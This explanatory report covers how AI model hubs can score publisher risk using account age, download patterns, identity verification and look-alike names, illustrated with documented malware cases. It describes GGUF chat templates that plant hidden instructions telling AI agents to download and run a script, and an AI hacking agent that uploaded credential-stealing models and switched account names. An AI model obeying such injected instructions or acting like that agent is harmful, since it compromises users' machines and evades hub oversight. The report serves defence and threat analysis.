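# Publisher risk scoring for AI model hubs: account age, download concentration and benchmark reproducibility

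## Model hubs, harmful uploads and how rare they are

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish trained AI models and download those of others. Hugging Face is the largest, with more than three million public models; ModelScope, OpenCSG and Kaggle are smaller. Most uploaders are researchers, companies and hobbyists sharing their work. A few spread malware, pass their files off as the work of a well-known laboratory, or advertise benchmark scores that their models do not reach. Nobody can inspect three million models by hand, so hubs, security firms and careful users look for shortcuts. One is to check attributes of the publisher, such as the account's age, its other releases, how its downloads divide among its models, and whether anyone else can reproduce its scores. Publisher risk scoring turns such attributes into a number that ranks publishers, or individual uploads, by how much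 scrutiny they need.

A publisher is the personal or organisational account under which a model appears. Each model has a repository, a versioned folder whose address combines the publisher's name with the repository's, as in deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1. The folder holds the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), small configuration files, sometimes Python code, and the text of the model card, a page that describes the model's purpose, ancestry and benchmark scores. The publisher writes the whole card. Every change to the folder creates a new revision identified by a hash. Users who request a model by name alone get the latest revision, but they can specify a hash to get exactly the same files later.

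### What happens when a user loads a model

Most users never open the folder. They use one line of code to give the repository's address to a software library, most often Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. The library downloads the configuration, builds an empty network of the right shape, opens the weight files and copies the numbers in. People who run models on their own computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama usually download a GGUF file, which packs weights and settings together. Either way, the computer processes files that a stranger wrote, which a hostile publisher can exploit in several ways.

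The best-known danger is an unsafe file format. PyTorch, the most popular framework for building neural networks, saves models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that a pickle file is a list of instructions, which Python carries out one after another to rebuild the stored object. One of these instructions calls a function with given arguments. A harmless file uses it to reassemble blocks of numbers, but a malicious file can use it to run an operating-system command while the model is still loading, with all the user's permissions.

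Casey and colleagues found that 59% of the 22,834 model files in Hugging Face's 4,023 most-downloaded repositories in March 2024 used formats they class as unsafe. Their unsafe category includes ONNX and NumPy files, which *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists as not vulnerable. Casey and colleagues' ONNX attack works only if the victim also loads the file's metadata or runs a script that comes with it. Without those two formats, the share falls to 40%.

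Safer formats exist, such as Hugging Face's Safetensors, which stores only numerical data. But Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, warn against treating any format as a guarantee of safety. They found six vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two tools whose developers had presented their loading methods as secure. Each vulnerability let an attacker run code. In one case, the file described the network in JSON, a plain-text data format, but the Keras loader accepted the name of an ordinary Python function as a layer and called it. Keras's developers have since tightened the check.

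Custom code is a more direct risk. A new architecture often needs Python that the Transformers library does not contain, so the publisher includes the missing files in the repository. They run only if the user enables the trust_remote_code option, and then they run like any other program on the machine. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). DeepSeek-R1 is one of them, so custom code alone is weak evidence of harm. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes a malicious case from November that the security company JFrog uncovered. A supposed variant of Meta's Llama included Python files that stole credentials before the library read any weights. Five hours later the same account uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging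 Face showed no warning.

A publisher can also bypass the library and supply a script for the user to run. In May 2026, for example, an imitation of an OpenAI release included a loader.py that fetched password-stealing malware, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

An attacker can hide instructions more subtly in a GGUF file's chat template, a small program that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads before every reply. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes templates that insert text the user never sees in the chat window. In three repositories, when the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The German site KIberblick's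 *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the attack works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run the command. Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as a secure format in 2024, and in their sense it still is, because opening the file runs none of the publisher's code on the operating system.

Altered weights leave even less evidence, because the file contains no malicious code, only numbers that look like those in any other model. A malicious publisher can train a model on poisoned examples so that it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears, then gives the answer the publisher chose. Casey and colleagues cite laboratory work on this.

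### Three risks in one score

These routes lead to different kinds of harm, and a single risk score easily runs them together.

Malicious code in a model attacks the computer of whoever loads the model. An analyst can look for it by reading the code, or by loading the model on an isolated machine and watching what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduces ModelShield, a tool that runs each model and records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. ModelShield raises an alarm when the sequence of calls matches one of 195 attack patterns. For example, it raises an alarm if a model reads a sensitive file and then sends the contents to an outside address, but usually not if the model only reads the file.

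A model can be harmful because of what it writes, even if its files contain no malware. It may help anyone who asks to plan an attack, or give sabotaged answers after a trigger phrase. Detecting this requires testing the model's answers, and testers may still miss a hidden trigger because they would have to hit on the phrase. Much of this risk involves no deceit. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. These tags mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. A publisher of such models may have an old account, a loyal following and accurate model cards, and a score based on those attributes would rate the publisher as safe.

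False claims are about a model's quality or its origin. Checking a benchmark score requires rerunning the benchmark on the same revision. Checking origin requires proof that the named laboratory controls the account, or a comparison of the files with the laboratory's own. Sometimes a simpler check is enough. Ali and Case describe a repository presented as a Qwen2 model, which should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was 10.2 kilobytes. The file contained a command that gave a remote attacker control of the user's machine, so the false claim was a way to deliver malicious code.

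The two often occur together, but not always. A publisher who inflates a mathematics score can ship safe files, and an account with a clean history can start distributing malware once someone steals its password. Evidence for one risk is therefore weak evidence about the others, so a hub has to decide which of the three it is trying to predict before using a score.

### What hub scanners check

Hugging Face does more scanning than its rivals. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, it checks every file for viruses at each commit (a saved change to a repository) using ClamAV, an antivirus engine for which Cisco supplies a version adapted to AI files. A second program, PickleScan, examines what a pickle file imports, and a third searches for passwords and keys that publishers have left in by accident. Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also analyse the model files. In *Hugging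 Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, Carreira and Quintero announced continuous checks of more than 2.2 million model and dataset repositories against VirusTotal's database of known malware.

Scan results appear as labels beside the files, and the hub does not automatically remove a file with a bad label. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case identified on Hugging Face in the spring of 2026, the hub's scanner had fully flagged six. All six were still online in September.

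Digregorio and colleagues compared five model hubs and found documented scanning only at Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues reviewed a partly different set in October 2025 and found no documented automated scanning at ModelScope, OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub.

Even Hugging Face's scanning has gaps. According to KIberblick, which cites the hub's documentation, the virus scan covers only files up to 2 GB, and the weights of a large model easily exceed that. Python files are another weak spot. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on the repositories with custom code in their study, and the tools flagged nothing in any code that would run during loading. The code may have been clean, but these tools mainly examine weight files and largely ignore the Python files beside them. In general, a scanner detects only patterns its makers anticipated, in file types it can read,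 so other attacks get through.

It is hard to say how often that happens. Ali and Case ran four common scanners on their 41 models, and the scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of them. But many of the 41 came from people demonstrating that they could beat a scanner, as is clear from repository names such as "picklescan-bypass-poc" (poc stands for proof of concept). Ordinary attackers probably evade scanners less often.

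The 41 models on the same list came from no more than twenty accounts, and one account had published nine of them. Once an analyst has confirmed one bad upload, there is good reason to check the publisher's other models, whatever the scanners report about each file. Hugging Face already relies on this kind of reasoning, as the first advice on its *Pickle Scanning* page is to load models from users and organisations you trust. For a newcomer deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar publisher, the account's public record is the obvious place to start.

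### How many uploads are malicious

Düzgün, whose project is called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts: the three with hostile instructions to agents, and two from an account named Mir2k that carried a Windows trojan behind the weights. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories contained GGUF files. About one in 45,000 of those repositories was therefore malicious.

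Five is a minimum, because the method looks only for hostile templates and for data hidden in GGUF files. It would miss a GGUF model with poisoned weights, and it does not cover pickle files or Python scripts elsewhere on the hub. The hub very likely held some harmful files of those types, since 29 of the 41 models on Ali and Case's list were still online in September and none was a GGUF file.

A one-day scan also misses what the hub has already removed. Two days before Düzgün's scan, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the case JFrog uncovered, on the same day the first of them appeared. The scan covered only one hub. KIberblick found an identical copy of one of the five files still available from Ollama's library on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five originals.

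Other counts are far higher. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports the highest, with 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models as of April 2025.

| Source | What it covers | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | 5 malicious | 1 in 45,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,000 models on a mirror of Hugging Face | 91 malicious | 1 in 7,700 |
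| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 new Hugging Face models | 41 malicious | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, later run to August 2026 | 224,164 Hugging Face models | 105 malicious | 1 in 2,100 |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | 14 malicious | 1 in 930 |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with issues | 1 in 27 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1,700, mostly because the parties count different things. Protect AI treats any code execution as unsafe regardless of intent, reasoning that an attacker can make a harmful payload look innocent. That rule is defensible for a company deciding what to let onto its own servers, but it is useless for measuring how many publishers are hostile, because plenty of files from honest publishers run code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page makes the same point about code inside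 weight files, and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that a "Dangerous" label on Hugging Face is not the same as a malicious finding by JFrog's own product.

Ali and Case ran all their static scanners, which inspect files without running them, on 10,000 models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, a rate not far from Protect AI's. The researchers checked the 565 by hand and confirmed eight as malicious. The other 557 contained functions that can do harm but used them for ordinary work. ModelShield had caught only five of the eight, so the 41 in the table is an undercount too.

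Files classed as malicious include both attacks and what appear to be experiments. Nine of the 14 files that Casey and colleagues found opened a backdoor on the user's machine. The rest opened a web browser, listed the files in a folder or printed "pwnd!", which looks more like experiment than attack. Ali and Case call only two of their 41 models real-world malware, and 35 of the 41 had no downloads when ModelShield detected them. Their later run produced two more real-world samples among its 105. Four in the 329,164 models of both runs is about one in 82,000, similar to Düzgün's figure for GGUF files. The comparison is rough because the formats and methods differ, but it suggests that about one repository in tens of thousands is a deliberate attack on the public. The higher rates in academic studies include many demonstrations.

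### What rarity does to a warning sign

A signal is an observable attribute that is more or less common among harmful publishers than among honest ones. A week-old account might be one. A signal's usefulness depends on the base rate, which is the share of all repositories that are harmful, and the likelihood ratio, which is the signal's frequency among harmful repositories divided by its frequency among honest ones. If 90% of harmful repositories and 5% of honest ones show a signal, its likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18.

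The two combine by a simple rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Taking Düzgün's count at face value, the odds of a repository being malicious rather than honest are 5 to 226,305 before any signal is applied. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of roughly 1 to 2,500 for a flagged repository. The signal catches 4 or 5 of the five malicious repositories but also flags 5% of the honest ones, or about 11,300, so a flagged repository picked at random is almost certainly honest.

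More signals help, provided they are independent, which means that among honest repositories (and likewise among malicious ones) showing one signal makes it no more likely to show another. With several signals of the same assumed strength, and a flag only where all of them are present, the expected numbers are these:

| Signals required | Malicious flagged | Honest flagged | Chance that a flagged repository is malicious |
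|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 11,315 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 566 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 28 | 11% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 70% |

The rule must require four conditions before a flagged repository is more likely to be malicious than not. With four conditions, it also misses about a third of malicious repositories, because each added condition is another that a malicious repository may not meet.

The 90% and 5% figures are assumptions, but real tools come close to them. On a test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless model files, Ali and Case found that the scanner ModelScan flagged 89% of the malicious files and 6.3% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 14. PickleScan flagged 94% and 6.3%, a ratio of 15. Requiring both scanners to flag a file leaves the ratio at about 14, rather than the roughly 200 expected if their results were independent, because both flag the same common Python function and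 so raised false alarms on the same 16 harmless files. Publisher attributes are prone to the same overlap. A new account usually also has few followers and few uploads, so these three facts are closer to one signal than to three.

The five malicious repositories all advertised their models as uncensored or abliterated. A rule that flagged every model with such a label would have caught all five, but the hub had more than 6,500 of these models in July, so at most about one in every 1,300 flagged models would have been malicious.

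Odds like these don't justify an accusation, but a hub can still use them to decide where to spend its effort. One copy of ModelShield scans about 4,900 models a day. At that speed, a test would take 47 days to cover all 226,310 repositories and just over two days to cover the 11,300 that a single signal picks out.

A hub that checks only new uploads may also start from a higher base rate, because hubs remove the malware they find, while harmless models stay online for years. All five of Düzgün's finds had gone online within the six days before the scan. Among the new uploads that Ali and Case examined in the spring, 41 in 105,000 were malicious by their definition. From that base rate, three independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 18 each are enough to reach 70%. If only the two samples of real-world malware are counted, the base rate drops to one in 52,500 and the hub needs four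 signals again.

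## Account age and publishing history

Account age looks like the simplest part of a publisher's record to use, because the hub logs when each account registers and nobody can backdate the entry. KIberblick advises readers to ask how long an account has been active before trusting its conversions of other people's models. But an old account may never have been active, and even an old, active account can replace a model's files overnight.

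### Four ways to measure age

Suppose a student registers on a hub on 27 March 2022, uploads a first model on 27 September 2023, publishes something every month until the following spring and then stops. On 1 November 2026 a new model appears under the account, and on 26 November somebody edits it. The next day, four reasonable measures of age give very different answers:

| Measure | Counted from | Result on 27 November 2026 |
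|---|---|---|
| Account age | registration | 4 years 8 months |
| Publishing age | first public upload | 3 years 2 months |
| Continuous activity | first upload after the latest gap of more than 90 days | 26 days |
| Revision age | latest change to the model's files | 1 day |

This account would pass a rule that only requires accounts to be more than a year old, but fail one that requires a year of steady publishing. Neither rule shows whether the student has come back or somebody else now has the password.

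A hub should tie the registration date to the account's permanent ID, because a publisher can change the visible name. Publishing age should start with the first repository that contains a model, since empty repositories are easy to create. Revision dates should come from the hub's own clock, because Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, records whatever date the uploader's computer supplies.

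### Two attacks from new accounts

Treating a new account as a warning sign rests on three premises. Hubs take down malicious uploads, so attackers have to keep opening new accounts. Honest publishers keep their accounts and accumulate releases. An attacker who wants an equally long record must either wait or spend money or effort to get someone else's account. If all three hold, new accounts are more common among attackers than among honest publishers.

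Two attacks from November 2026 fit the pattern. In the one JFrog uncovered, a new account uploaded a fake Llama model on 24 November. ThreatRoundup reports that the model's hidden code ran 14 seconds later on the machine that had uploaded it, because the attacker was an AI agent testing its own work. The code sent the agent's task list and the credentials it found, including the agent's own OpenAI key and database password, to a Hugging Face repository. JFrog's researchers concluded that the agent was ARTEX, which was built for hacking, and that it was running on GPT-5.4. They could not identify the person directing it.

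The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader (the code that prepares text for a model) would handle them. Next, it published its second model, which had no weights, under a new account name. This model checked for settings and folders typical of one model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled the repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim.

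Account age would have marked the second model as suspect when the hub's scanners showed no warning, provided that the hub tracked the account by its ID. A user who knew only the new name could not connect it to the first upload.

The Mir2k attack was slower. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), an article from a Japanese site that covers downloadable models, dates the account to 22 November. The account created 14 repositories that day, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve were empty and named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B. The attacker may have planned to fill them when the real models came out. The other two offered uncensored versions of existing models, with files added on 22 and 24 November.

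The trojan, called ollie, was stored after the weights in both files from the start, but programs such as llama.cpp never read that part of a file. At first the chat templates were clean and nothing could start the trojan. On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who ran that line extracted the trojan from the model file and launched it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Faisal reports that the attacker replaced the templates again about nine hours later. The new version searched the user's whole profile for the model instead of one fixed location.

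Anyone who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. The files already had extra data at the end, which Düzgün's published scanner detects, but antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the files. Downloads of the five malicious models in Düzgün's scan rose from 1,502 to 2,428 between 26 and 27 November. Nearly all the new downloads were of Mir2k's two models, so several hundred copies probably had the trigger.

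### The age of the latest revision

The late edit could still have reached users who waited for others to try the model first. A user who waited three days after upload could have downloaded Mir2k's first model from 25 November, but a download on the evening of the 26th would have contained the malicious version. Counting three days from the latest revision would have delayed the download until 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had disabled the repository. Developers of package managers, which install software libraries, already count this way. Since 2025, pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, has let users refuse any version published less than a chosen time ago.

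A waiting period works only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime, and its protection partly depends on less patient users being exposed first. Users can also avoid unexpected changes by pinning a revision by its hash. In Mir2k's case, a user who pinned the hash on 24 November would have kept getting a file that contained a trojan but no instruction to launch it, which was safer than the new version but still not safe.

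Revision age is a weak input to a risk score because every honest correction, such as a fix to a faulty chat template, resets it to zero. A hub can make better use of an edit by treating it as a new upload, scanning the model again and withdrawing any approval it gave to the earlier revision. Otherwise an attacker can pass review with one file and distribute another.

Repository age is of little use in judging a publisher when the underlying model is new. Mir2k presented its second upload as an uncensored version of Inkling 2 Mini, a model from Thinking Machines Lab. Local Model Watch's *Inkling 2 MiniのGGUF版が公開、1Mコンテキスト対応のMoEマルチモーダルモデル* (2026) had reported the release of a GGUF version only on 21 November. Unsloth, an established publisher with 40,600 followers, offered its own conversion, *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF*, which must have been nearly as new as Mir2k's, so a user could distinguish the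 two by their publishers' histories but not by their repository dates.

### How long malicious accounts last

Hugging Face disabled the agent's repositories within a day and Mir2k's within about a week, but removal is often slower. Ali and Case found one malicious model that gave a remote attacker a command line on the victim's computer. It went undetected for three days and had 108 downloads by then. Of the malicious models they found, 29 were still online in September after at least 17 weeks, though many were probably demonstrations, which a hub has less reason to remove quickly.

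Software registries have a longer record than AI model hubs. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm et al., 2020) examined 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the main registries for JavaScript, Python and Ruby. On average, a package had been available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported it. By then, an account created on the day of the upload would have been almost seven months old.

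If a hub calculates the score at upload, slow removal of an attacker's first model doesn't affect that model's score, because the account is still new, but it can make the attacker's next model look safer. If the first model goes unnoticed for seven months, the second comes from an account with seven months of apparently clean history. A hub that finds a malicious file should therefore recheck everything the publisher has uploaded since, rather than count the intervening time in the account's favour.

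Attackers' accounts are also older than known cases suggest. An attacker who uploads malware on the account's first day can be caught in the first week, but lists of malicious accounts omit attackers who are still waiting to upload any.

### Honest newcomers

Account age is a weaker signal of risk when many honest uploads also come from new accounts. The likelihood ratio for a young account is the share of malicious uploads that come from young accounts divided by the share of honest uploads that do. The first share cannot exceed 100%, so if 5% of honest uploads come from accounts less than a week old, the ratio is at most 100 divided by 5, or 20, even if every attacker uses a new account.

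Ali and Case's spring scan, with its two samples of real-world malware among 105,000 new uploads, gives a sense of scale. If both had come from accounts less than a week old, a rule that flagged all such accounts would have given these results:

| Assumed share of honest uploads from accounts under a week old | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Honest uploads flagged | Chance that a flagged upload is malware |
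|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 21,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 5% | 20 | 5,250 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,050 | 1 in 530 |

Choosing between these rows requires data on the ages of honest accounts, which Hugging Face could collect from its own logs. The likelihood ratio cannot be measured from the November attacks, because they give the ages of only a few malicious accounts. Even in the most favourable row, there are more than 500 honest uploads for each malicious one.

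Some new publishers release important models. Mistral AI, a French laboratory, was founded in April 2023 and released its first model that September, so it had at most five months of history on any hub. A warning label on every new account would have applied to that model, one of the year's most important open releases. It would also discourage students and small teams, who have no press coverage to make up for a short record.

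A hub can avoid most of this by using account age to choose which uploads to examine, but leaving it out of what users see. The 105,000 models arrived over six weeks, or about 2,500 a day, and one copy of Ali and Case's ModelShield can test that many automatically. Human reviewers have less capacity. If 5% of uploads came from new accounts, a reviewer would have about 125 a day to consider, so the hub would still need another reason to pick one, such as custom code or a file far too small for the model it is labeled as. For a laboratory's first release, proof that the laboratory controls the account is much more useful than the account's age.

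### Old accounts in new hands

An old account is reassuring only if the same person still controls it. In May 2022 an attacker took over ctx, a small Python package on PyPI whose last release dated from December 2014. The maintainer's email address used an expired domain, which the attacker registered and used to reset the account's password. The attacker then published versions that sent users' stored credentials to an outside server. The publisher's account was more than seven years old, but its current period of continuous activity had only just begun.

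In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2022), Nusrat Zahan and colleagues checked the metadata of 1.63 million npm packages for six warning signs of security weakness. One sign was a maintainer email address at an expired domain. They found 2,818 of these addresses, and anyone who bought the domains could have taken over the accounts and, through them, 8,494 packages. Another sign was an inactive package with inactive maintainers. Most of the 470 developers surveyed supported three of the six signs.

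In this research, a long history can raise the risk because it makes an account worth stealing, and if the account has long been silent, its owner may not notice the theft. Adding points for every year since registration would therefore give dormant accounts the wrong score. A better rule would give credit for a long record but suspend that credit when an account publishes after a long gap, at least until the owner confirms the login with a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

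Zahan and colleagues measured how exposed accounts were to takeover. They did not compare the ages of malicious and honest maintainers, so their figures cannot fill the gap in the table above. The takeover route applies to any model hub that resets passwords by email. The damage also spreads the same way, since anyone who requests the model by name without specifying a revision gets the thief's version.

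Inactivity is weaker evidence of neglect on a model hub than on npm. A software package that nobody has touched for three years probably has unfixed bugs and may no longer work with newer libraries. A model's weights, however, can be finished on the day of release, and a researcher may publish one good model with a paper and never return. On both platforms, activity that suddenly resumes after a long gap deserves attention.

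An owner can also willingly give someone else publishing rights. In 2018 the developer of event-stream, a popular npm package he no longer used, gave a volunteer the right to publish it. The volunteer added a dependency that stole bitcoin. No password leaked, and the package's history remained intact. The same problem arises on a model hub when an organisation adds a member, because the newcomer's uploads appear under the organisation's name and benefit from its age. A score should include how long the uploader has belonged to the organisation, where the hub records that.

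### An attacker who waited

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, is the best-documented case of an attacker deliberately building a good record. Somebody using the name Jia Tan opened a GitHub account in 2021 and sent the project a small, harmless patch on 29 October 2021. More patches followed. In spring 2022, other accounts with hardly any trace elsewhere online complained on the project's mailing list that its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over the project. Collin, who maintained the tools unpaid and had written about his mental health problems, gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility. By March 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

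The release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took roughly half a second longer than they should. By then the release had reached mainly test versions and fast-moving editions of Linux.

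Jia Tan had waited 848 days between the first patch and the backdoored release. The three attacks on established records and new ones look quite different when set side by side, at the moment each malicious version appeared:

| | Account age | Continuous activity | Revision age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's first model | 4 days | 4 days | new |
| ctx | over 7 years | new | new |
| XZ Utils | about 3 years | over 2 years | new |

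A threshold on account age would have caught only Mir2k, while one on continuous activity would also have caught ctx. The only feature all three cases share is a new revision, which every honest update also has. The publisher's record doesn't help against an attacker like Jia Tan, so defenders have to examine the release itself. In this case, the attacker added one of the pieces that activated the backdoor only to the packaged release, so comparing it with the public source code could have exposed the difference.

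### Whether AI agents make waiting cheaper

The attack on XZ Utils took years of competent programming and some skilled manipulation, for a single target. Few criminals would put in that much work. Building a credible history on a model hub takes less effort. A script can convert other laboratories' models to GGUF, and a year of such conversions looks like the record of a helpful volunteer. AI agents can do the tasks that scripts do badly, such as writing varied model cards, answering users' questions and fixing the faults they report. An hour of this work each month would keep an account active, so an agent would not need to be able to complete a year-long task.

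The agent that JFrog caught had some of the necessary tools. ThreatRoundup's summary mentions a pool of residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections and can make accounts run by one operator look unrelated. But the agent made no attempt to build a history, and it leaked its own keys within seconds of its first upload. The case is good evidence that agents can publish and revise malware quickly, but not that they can stay unnoticed for months.

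Attackers currently have little reason to let an account age before publishing. Mir2k's two models had 1,946 downloads five days after the account appeared. If hubs or users began to distrust new accounts, attackers would have a reason to prepare accounts in advance, because older accounts would get better scores under any system that relies on age.

The cost of holding accounts until they age depends on how many survive. If a hub closes a share *q* of an attacker's waiting accounts each month, the share left after *m* months is (1 − *q*)^*m*. At 5% a month, 54 accounts out of 100 last a year. At 20%, only seven do, so the attacker has to start with about 15 accounts for each one that lasts a year. Agents reduce the cost of maintaining each account, but they improve its odds of survival only if they are also good at avoiding detection.

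An attacker who owns many accounts also risks losing them all, because one mistake can expose the rest. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, traced a malicious npm package to a cluster of linked public personas. The package's operator had used Hugging Face to distribute malware and store stolen data. If a hub can make such connections, an attacker may lose a year of preparation on all the accounts at once. The hub needs evidence of common control, such as shared access keys or files, because a waiting account behaves just like an honest hobbyist's until the attack.

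## Verified identity and control of a publisher's name

A publisher's good record counts in its favour only if that same publisher is now offering the files. Someone who downloads deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1 assumes that the account belongs to DeepSeek, that DeepSeek still controls it, and that the files came from DeepSeek. Each assumption can fail separately. An impostor can register a similar name, an attacker can take over the real account, and an intruder on the hub's servers could alter files without touching the account. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder obtained several of its internal credentials in July, but it found no sign of tampering with public models.

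Different evidence bears on each assumption:

| Evidence | Who is the publisher? | Is the owner still the same? | Did the files come from the publisher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified badge | Ties the organisation to a web domain | Only when staff checked | No evidence |
| Link from the laboratory's own website | Good evidence | Only if the link is up to date | No evidence |
| Unchanged account ID | No evidence | Same account, but perhaps a thief's | No evidence |
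| Pinned revision hash | No evidence | No evidence, but it blocks a new owner's files | Same files as before, whoever made them |
| Valid signature | Good evidence if the user knows whose key it is | Good evidence if earlier releases used the same key and it has not leaked | Good evidence unless the key has leaked |

### How Hugging Face verifies an organisation

To request verification on Hugging Face, an administrator enters the organisation's web domain in its settings, and staff review the request. In the company forum thread *Organization Verification*, abdusahmbzuai asked why a request was still pending, and an employee replied that staff did the checks by hand. According to a later reply in the thread, members' email addresses must use the same domain. The procedure seems to have changed little since. In *Organization email domain pending verification*, KhalidF was recently told that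 staff review these domains regularly and that the badge appears if everything looks good.

The badge is strong evidence of identity if the user already knows the domain, because an outsider can't easily get an email address at deepseek.com. It is much weaker evidence for an unfamiliar domain, because anyone can register one for a few dollars. The organisation page *Martinomics*, for instance, has the badge but lists only one member and no public models. Nothing suggests the organisation is harmful, but its badge is not evidence of a track record or safe files.

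According to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, any user whose email address matches an organization's domain can become a member. If a company let its domain expire, a buyer could create such an address and try to join, much as the attacker in the ctx case used an expired domain to reset a password. A hub can reduce this risk by rechecking domains periodically and withdrawing the badge when one changes hands.

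A name without a badge proves very little, because Hugging Face lets anyone register any name that isn't taken. In the *Organization Verification* thread, a company complained that somebody else had registered its name and was using its logo. A Hugging Face employee, who assumed that the company was Jina AI, suggested verifying a new organisation under a slightly different name, asking the holder for a transfer, or writing to the legal department. The first option would have left the more obvious name with the account the company had complained about, so users can't assume that the most natural spelling is the genuine one.

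*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reports that 199 of 6,243 organisations on Hugging Face, or 3.19%, had verification badges. The hub has grown enormously since, and there appears to be no newer public count. At that rate, a missing badge would be almost worthless as a warning. Even if no harmful organisation had a badge, 96.8% of honest ones would lack one too, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.03. A missing badge is more informative when an account resembles a well-known publisher that does have one.

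### Look-alike names and copied model cards

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes a malicious model in an account that posed as the retail company Alshaya Group. Loading the model would have sent the user's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, to the attacker's server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 used a similar publisher name, Open-OSS, and a model card copied almost word for word.

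A hub can measure how closely a name resembles a popular one. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar et al., 2025) describes a system that searches six software registries, including Hugging Face, for imitations of popular names. The system treats names above a download threshold as potential targets and compares less popular names with them.

Levenshtein distance measures how similar two names are by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. ConfuGuard looks for names no more than two edits apart. For example, TheBlock is two edits from TheBloke, an account known for quantised models (copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory).

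Edit distance misses names that look different but mean much the same. The publisher names meta-llama and facebook-llama are seven edits apart, yet a user who knows that Facebook became Meta could believe either is genuine. ConfuGuard therefore also turns each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model has learned to make similar for related names. It compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by cosine similarity:

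similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. ConfuGuard's threshold is 0.93 for most names. For two-part addresses like those on Hugging Face, it compares the parts separately, with thresholds of 0.90 for the publisher's name and 0.99 for the model's. Otherwise, two models from the same laboratory would look like imitations of each other.

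Honest conversions of a model, such as Unsloth's conversion of Inkling 2 Mini, keep the original name because users search for it. A rule based only on model names would flag them all. The publisher's name is better evidence, since an honest converter has no reason to adopt a name like the laboratory's. But a strict edit-distance rule misses some impostors. Open-OSS is four edits from OpenAI, and ConfuGuard's limit is two, so only the embedding could have caught it.

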